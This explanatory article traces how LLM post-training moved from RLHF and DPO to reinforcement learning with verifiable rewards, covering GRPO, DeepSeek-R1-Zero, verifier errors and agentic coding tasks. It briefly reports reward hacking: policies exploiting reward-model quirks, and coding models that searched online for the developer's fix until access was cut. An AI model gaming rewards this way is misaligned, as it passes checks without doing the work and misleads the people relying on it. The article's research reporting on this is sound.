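# How reinforcement learning for reasoning turned post-training from preference tuning into capability training

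## What post-training was for before reasoning models

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text and gains most of its knowledge and fluency. Post-training turns the model into something people can use, such as an assistant that answers questions or writes code. Between 2022 and 2024, AI companies presented it mainly as a way to make models follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Since then, its largest part has become reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems with checkable answers, which aims to make models more capable. This newer training uses much of the same method as the older kind, but it rewards answers for being correct rather than for being preferred.

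Lambert (2026), a researcher who has post-trained several openly published models, says in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the term "post-training" came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its first prominent public use came with GPT-4 in March 2023. In the abstract of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI credited a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual and better at keeping to desired behaviour. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its makers intend, and at that point the two terms meant nearly the same thing.

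### The base model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*.

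Researchers call the model at this stage a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. Lambert's RLHF Book shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the same answer in a usable form, with Bush's name, his dates in office and nothing more.

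### Imitation first, then comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made a three-step pipeline the standard for post-training in those years. Applying the three steps to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, produced InstructGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. People write good responses to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, has the same form as in pretraining:

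$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y^{*}$ is the response a person wrote, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each token of that response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Only the data has changed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this step.

Imitation has an obvious limit, which is that somebody has to write the good answer. It is often easier to look at two answers and pick the better one, and the second step exploits this. The SFT model produces several responses to the same prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance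 that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The response that won the comparison is $y_w$ and the one that lost is $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

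averaged over all the pairs that people have judged. The loss is small when the reward model put the winner well ahead. It is large when it put the loser ahead: for a two-point gap, about 0.13 in the first case and 2.13 in the second. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to get many comparisons. But the comparisons were noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of people outside its training group about 70% of the time. It could therefore predict a labeller's preferences almost as well as another labeller could, which is useful but well short of measuring quality.

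### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a number that grades the attempt, called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned a high reward. It is never shown a correct answer. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose what to do next. Here the policy is the language model, and each choice is a token. A rollout is one complete attempt, which here means a full response. In a classical control problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the reward is known and arrives at every step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model's score substitutes for a known reward and grades the response as a whole.

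In each round of the third step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT), and the policy generates a response to each. The reward model scores the responses, and another network predicts what the reward will be. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that tokens from responses that scored above the prediction become more likely, and tokens from those that scored below it become less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far a single update can move the policy. They generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 distinct prompts, in 500 batches.

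The policy does not chase the reward alone. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward when prompts come from the dataset $D$ and responses come from the policy being trained. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, so a response that had become a thousand times likelier would lose about 0.14 points of reward. Even this small penalty matters.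 Human ratings were poor when Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, and also when they set it to 2.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that without the penalty, the policy can start producing text for which the scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem at Anthropic. The researchers split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because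 the policy was learning that model's quirks.

Past some point, more RLHF optimisation raises the reward model's score without improving the answers. This is probably one reason post-training stayed small.

### Dropping the separate reward model

Fitting a second large model and generating text throughout training is expensive and fiddly. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). They started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

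$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and scales each response up or down according to its reward. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": one must still divide the results by whatever number makes them add up to one. Nobody can compute that number cheaply, because it sums over every possible response. But the relation also runs backwards. It gives the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a piece that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that awkward piece cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. With $s(y)$ as shorthand for the $\beta \log$ term, it is

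$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogue. Lambert is slightly less enthusiastic, crediting DPO with roughly 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. This suited groups without a large company's budget, and DPO dominated openly published models in 2024.

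### What InstructGPT gained and lost

RLHF became well known because contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

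The preference for InstructGPT looks real. Many of the test prompts came from customers already using an earlier InstructGPT, so they suited a model that expects instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues found much the same preference on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. New contractors who had produced none of the training data also agreed. It is still the preference of a few dozen people, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's written guidelines.

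The models got worse on several academic benchmarks after tuning. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt. The last column shows results for the released recipe, which mixes pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
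| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would tempt developers to ship unaligned models. On DROP, most of the loss had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss on the other three benchmarks. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the drift penalty did not restore the scores, even with a $\beta$ of 2, a hundred times the default.

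All this took little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine doing a thousand trillion calculations a second does in a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, about 1.65% of the pretraining figure. The share spent on learning preferences was even smaller, because the 60 also covers the pretraining text mixed into that stage, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout.

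### Why it looked like a matter of manner

The purpose of early post-training came partly from the method's origins in alignment research. OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, and the public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes it as the first time the company had used its alignment research in a product. The criteria were "helpful, honest and harmless", but InstructGPT was really only strong on helpfulness. Its contractors put helpfulness ahead of the other two when they judged training data, and the model mostly did what users asked even when that could do harm. When asked to be offensive, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

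Bai and colleagues collected data on harmlessness as well as helpfulness. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. In another, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The two aims conflicted, and a reward model fitted to one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, but a reward model fitted to both could learn when to help and when to decline politely. By GPT-4, refusal had become a separate training target. OpenAI had copies of GPT-4 grade responses against a written rubric, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The finished model complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

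When OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection on GPT-4 before and after RLHF, the average score barely changed, going from 73.7% to 74.0%. Individual exams shifted more, with AP Chemistry up 13 points and AP Calculus down 9, but many of these exams have only a few dozen questions, and the gains and losses roughly cancel. The base model's confidence in its answers had matched its accuracy well, and post-training made that match considerably worse. On medical questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports scores 3 to 5% higher for the base model than for the released one.

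Findings like these contributed to a view that the 2023 paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* named the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. *The RLHF Book* describes this belief as widespread in 2023 but rejects it, mainly because of later results from reinforcement learning on mathematics.

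That reading was reasonable for the training of the time, and OpenAI had said something similar. It wrote that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting, because a procedure using under 2% of pretraining's compute and data has little room to teach anything new. Since this argument depends on the small budget, it leaves open what a much larger run might do with a reward that stayed reliable under more optimisation.

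### Ability that people could not reach

Unlocking abilities the model already had made it much more useful in practice, so the old post-training was more than alignment work. An ability that appears only after an expert has spent an hour on the prompt is not much use to a customer. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, though both were rare in its tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but less reliably and with more careful prompting. On one code question that Ouyang and colleagues show, GPT-3 gave an answer only about half the time.

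GPT-4's flat exam average is weak evidence about this kind of gain, because OpenAI tested the models on multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, the format in which a base model needs least help. It did not compare them on written answers, where the tuned model's skill at following instructions would probably have given it an advantage that a user would count as ability. The test therefore left out most of what RLHF was good at. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF.

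Bai and colleagues reported that the tax became a benefit in larger models. RLHF hurt their small models across a range of standard language tests, but it improved the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompts contained no examples. They also applied RLHF to models already tuned on Python code, using feedback on ordinary conversation and none on programming. The models still got better at programming, presumably because they had become better at doing what the prompt asked. OpenAI wanted such gains too. The GPT-4 credits list a team for code capability under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", alongside the teams for refusals and model safety.

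## How training on checkable answers produces reasoning

RLHF stops helping once the policy learns to write text that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this problem on tasks where a program, called the verifier, can check the answer. For example, the sum of all primes below 20 is 77, so the verifier can check a reply against that number, and no second model has to be trained to judge it. The verifier returns a positive reward, usually 1, for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes the rest of the process as very similar to RLHF.

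### Scoring a group of attempts

Training begins with a problem and a known reference answer. The trainer prompts the model to work through the problem and put its final answer where it is easy to extract, often inside a box. The trainer then samples several attempts from the current policy. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so one may contain an arithmetic error while another reaches the correct answer. The verifier extracts the final answer from each attempt, compares it with the reference answer and returns the reward.

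Next, the trainer converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its expectation from an extra network that is usually about as large as the policy. This is costly, and the network has a hard job, because halfway through a long piece of reasoning the model may still notice a mistake and correct it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the extra network and uses the group's average reward instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, its advantage is

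$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages of a group always add up to zero, so the two large positive advantages balance the six small negative ones. The table shows how this changes with the number of correct attempts.

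| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or failure among the eight attempts changes the model more than a common one. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The denominator is also zero, so practical code adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from that problem in that round, even though the eight attempts used computing time.

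A base model that never samples a correct answer gets no reward to learn from, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They measured pass@8, the share of problems a model solves at least once in eight attempts, and found that every base model they tested solved some problems. Sampling a larger group of attempts makes a success on a hard problem more likely. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, has about 47%.

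### Updating the model

The last step makes tokens from attempts with positive advantages likelier and tokens from the others less likely. Let $x$ be the problem, $y_i$ the $i$-th attempt, $|y_i|$ its length in tokens and $y_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token. GRPO compares the policy it is updating, $\pi_\theta$, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the attempts:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

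A ratio $\rho$ of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% likelier since sampling. The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

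The main term in the objective is $\rho_{i,t}A_i$. When the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability increases the objective. When it is negative, lowering the probability increases it. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and taking the minimum removes any gain from going further. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 doesn't increase the objective any further. In a wrong attempt, the same is true of lowering it below 0.24. This limits how much the trainer changes the model in response to one batch.

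The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term is the drift penalty from RLHF, measured against the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. GRPO estimates it for each token as $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$, which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The remaining parts average over the tokens in an attempt, the attempts in the group, and the problems.

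Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. If a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too, and if a wrong attempt contains nine sound steps and one slip, the update discourages all ten. These errors even out over many attempts because sound steps turn up in both correct and wrong attempts, while slips turn up mostly in wrong ones. On balance, training reinforces a habit like checking a result if it tends to go with correct answers. A reward for the final answer can therefore shape all the text before it without anyone specifying what good reasoning looks like.

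GRPO and RLVR are separate ideas, though they are now usually used together. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, and training on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. PPO can also work with a verifier. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH, PPO did much worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is mostly that it needs less compute and less tuning.

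### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers had used correct answers as a training signal for language models before 2024. Lambert traces the approach through several research projects from 2022 onwards, but these either stayed small or improved mathematics and coding while weakening other abilities. It became prominent on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on that chain of thought, and reported that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time.

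In the announcement, OpenAI also compared an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o by the older standard of human preference. o1-preview was much better at problems with checkable answers, and people strongly preferred it for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but they did not prefer it for some language tasks. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm, its training problems or how it computed rewards.

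The name RLVR came two months later. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used it for the last stage of training a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI, in which a response earned a reward only if a program verified it as correct. On the largest model, this stage raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" covers more cases, because a program can check whether a response follows a formatting instruction, for example, even when there is no single right response.

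DeepSeek then released a reasoning model trained this way and published a full account of it. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared as a preprint in January and in *Nature* that September. The released model, also called DeepSeek-R1, went through several kinds of training. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, was the more informative experiment because DeepSeek post-trained it only with RLVR.

### The R1-Zero experiment

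DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that imitating human solutions might hold the model back, because people tend to leave out the reflection and checking that led them to an answer. They prompted the model to write a reasoning process and then an answer, with markers around each part, but did not tell it to reflect or suggest how it should solve problems.

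The reward came from two fixed rules. An accuracy reward checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran submitted code against tests, and a format reward checked that the model put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, along with others in programming, science and logic. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question and ran GRPO for 10,400 steps, which took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

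Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the finished model, according to the preprint. The revised paper gives the final figure as 77.9%, as does Nature Asia in its report on the Nature version. In the preprint, taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Accuracy improved more on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on easier problems reached 90 to 95% early on and stayed there.

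The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The R1-Zero scores come from the revised paper.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
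| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1134 | 1444 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (share of replies preferred) | 70.0 | 24.7 |

R1-Zero was far ahead on problems with checkable answers but far behind on what post-training was originally meant to improve. I would not expect such a clear split from a method that made the model better at everything.

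To keep the model from memorising answers, DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but it acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. The CNMO result is good evidence against memorisation, because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended in July 2024. The phrase "without supervised data" means that R1-Zero had no supervised stage. Its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which certainly included worked solutions, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

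#### Longer responses

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The company counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one widely discussed example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through some algebra, noted an "aha moment" and started the problem again.

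Going back over its work could help a model because it gives the model more chances to catch a mistake, and GRPO reinforces whatever goes with correct answers. But the aha moment is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it already produced "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. They also found that such reflection was more common in the finished R1-Zero but did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Some of the growth in response length may also come from a flaw in GRPO, covered below.

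#### Unreadable reasoning

The model's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages, probably because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. After the reasoning, the model gave its answer without explanation. None of this lowered its reward, because the verifier checked only the final answer and the markers.

DeepSeek later tested this on a smaller model that also mixed languages. Without a reward for sticking to one language, the model mixed them more and more during training. With the reward, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores dropped slightly. For the released R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and preference tuning to the pipeline.

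### Why a verifier lasts longer than a reward model

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy drifts, but a mathematics verifier's do not, because it extracts the answer and compares it with a reference, however strange the preceding reasoning has become. Further training against the verifier mostly produces more correct answers, since the policy has few other ways to earn reward.

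When DeepSeek trained a model against a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. DeepSeek therefore used no learned reward models for R1-Zero, which it trained for 10,400 steps on fixed rules. It needed them for R1 on tasks like writing, but ran only hundreds of steps with them because it could not fully trust their rewards.

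Bai and colleagues saw their two reward models start to disagree after about 150,000 samples. *DAPO* (2025), a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 problems with 16 attempts each in every round of training. It passed 150,000 attempts within its first 20 rounds, while the learning rate was still warming up. The models and tasks were very different, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

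The drift penalty has also become less important. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes the main reason for it, and both they and *DAPO* dropped it. Dropping it also saves the memory needed for the reference model. DeepSeek kept a penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the model could move far from its starting point over a full run. Some newer work, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also omits the penalty.

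### Where verifiers go wrong

A verifier is more reliable than a reward model, but it is still a proxy, because it checks only the answer and the trainer usually wants good reasoning as well. Verifiers make a few kinds of error, and GRPO's arithmetic shows roughly how much damage each kind does.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. If all eight attempts disagree with it, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from them, which only wastes computing time. Training does harm when one attempt makes a mistake that matches the wrong reference. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update makes the other seven less likely, though some of them may be correct. According to Lambert, RLVR can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, so the same wrong reference can cause this harm repeatedly.

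A model can also reach the right answer by luck. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options and a reward for picking the correct one. Random guessing would succeed on average in two to four attempts in a group of 16. If the reasoning had no bearing on which guesses succeeded, the updates to that reasoning would roughly cancel over many groups and leave mostly noise. A bad habit that succeeds more often than chance, such as eliminating options by their wording, is a worse problem because training will strengthen it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never works, though a model can still make two errors that offset each other and produce the right answer.

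This weakness limits which problems trainers can use. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and a proof has no final number to compare. Software can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Isabelle, but the model then has to write in that language.

Finally, a verifier can reject correct work. A crude one may fail to recognise $\frac{1}{2}$ and 0.5 as the same number, and more complicated expressions can take many equivalent forms. Because it is hard to write rules for all of them, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that their answers were whole numbers. If the original answer had the form $\frac{a+\sqrt{b}}{c}$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. This makes checking easy but lets through a few more wrong answers. If the true answer is $\frac{3+\sqrt{5}}{2}$, an attempt that reaches $\frac{4+\sqrt{3}}{3}$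 is also marked correct, because both give 10.

Length limits cause the same kind of error. Trainers cap how long an attempt can run, and an attempt that hits the cap has no final answer, so it counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. When *DAPO* left these unfinished attempts out of the update, its model's AIME score rose from 30 to 36.

The *DAPO* experiment measures the harm from cutting attempts short, but I have seen no equally direct evidence on wrong references or lucky guesses. I suspect lucky guesses matter more, at least on multiple-choice questions, because they are so common.

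### Repairs to GRPO

R1's success led many researchers to try reproducing it on other base models, as in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), and their attempts exposed several faults in GRPO. *DAPO* started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. Plain GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. *DAPO* then added its fixes to GRPO one at a time.

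| Fault | Repair | AIME 2024 after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None addressed (plain GRPO) | None | 30 |
| Unfinished attempts count as wrong | Leave them out of the update | 36 |
| Attempts become nearly identical, so the model stops exploring | Allow larger increases for unlikely tokens | 38 |
| Length limit gives no warning | Penalise attempts gradually as they near it | 41 |
| Tokens in long attempts count for less | Weight every token in the group equally | 42 |
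| Groups with all right or all wrong attempts teach nothing | Discard them and sample more until the batch is full | 50 |

The scores are cumulative, so applying the repairs in a different order might have divided the gains differently. But the last repair brought the largest jump, and it addresses the empty rows in the earlier table of advantages. As a model improves, it solves more problems on every attempt, so a growing part of each batch stops contributing to training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses the same filter, keeping only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

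The fix for lost variety is to change the clipping rule. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The rule therefore lets the model become more certain of its usual choices but holds back unusual ones that worked. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let training drive the probability of some tokens to zero.

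Liu and colleagues traced two other biases to the divisions in GRPO's formulas. One comes from dividing by $|y_i|$, the length of the attempt. In the example with two correct attempts out of eight, each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 100 tokens, that is −0.0058 per token, but over 1,000 tokens it is −0.00058. Longer wrong answers are penalized less per token, so training pushes the model towards them. Researchers had often taken growing responses as a sign of deeper reasoning, but this bias offers another explanation for part of the growth.

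Dividing by the standard deviation introduces the other bias, which gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, where the rewards hardly vary. If one of 64 attempts succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the division multiplies every difference from the mean by about eight. If half the attempts succeed, it only doubles them.

A corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer without changing reasoning performance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of Dr. GRPO training on eight GPUs. The base model had already seen question-and-answer data in pretraining, which probably made the training easier.

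## How the method was extended to coding and tool-using agents

A model can solve a mathematics problem in one long response, but fixing a bug in a large program takes many turns. In each turn the model calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. A model that works this way is called an agent. In August 2025, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues noted in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* that most research on reinforcement learning for language models still dealt with single-turn problems. The GRPO update carries over to agents almost unchanged, but each task needs an environment, meaning the files, tools and verifier used to attempt and score it. Attempts also take much longer, and one reward has to cover hundreds of decisions.

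### One software task, from bug report to reward

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its first in-house reasoning model, explains how to make training tasks from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared codebase. A useful pull request fixes a reported problem and adds tests for the fix.

Suppose a developer fixed a calendar library that crashed on 29 February. Microsoft AI's pipeline installs the version from just before the fix in a container, an isolated environment that starts in the same state every time. The bug report becomes the prompt, and the developer's new tests, which the model can't see, become part of the verifier.

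The pipeline runs the test suite on the broken code and again on the code with the developer's repair. It then uses the tests that went from failing to passing to check whether an attempt fixes the bug, and the tests that passed both times to check whether it breaks something else.

The model has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files by replacing a piece of text. It might search for the code that handles dates, write a short script that reproduces the crash, change a line, and discover that the change breaks a different function. The container returns the output of every command, which is added to the text so far, and the model continues from there. The attempt ends when the model replies without calling a tool or reaches a limit on turns, time or text length.

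The grader then restores any test files the model has altered, adds the hidden tests and runs everything. The attempt earns credit only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. Microsoft AI also restricts internet access and deletes the repository's later history, because models otherwise searched for the developer's fix.

### Where the tasks come from

Most pull requests are unsuitable. Microsoft AI started with 102 million and ended up with one task for about every 380.

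| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests on GitHub | 102 million |
| Accepted, under 15 files, with tests and a linked problem report | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent can build a working container | 2.08 million |
| At least one test goes from failing to passing | 745,452 |
| The developer's fix passes and an empty change fails, over repeated trials | 265,617 |

The last stage also removes tests that give different results on the same code, because rewards based on them would be random. A task can be unfair even when its tests are reliable. Some problem reports contained little more than "fix things", so the model would have had to guess what the hidden tests checked. Sound work can then fail, as it can when a reference answer is wrong. Microsoft AI has an agent inspect each task and rewrite reports that are too vague.

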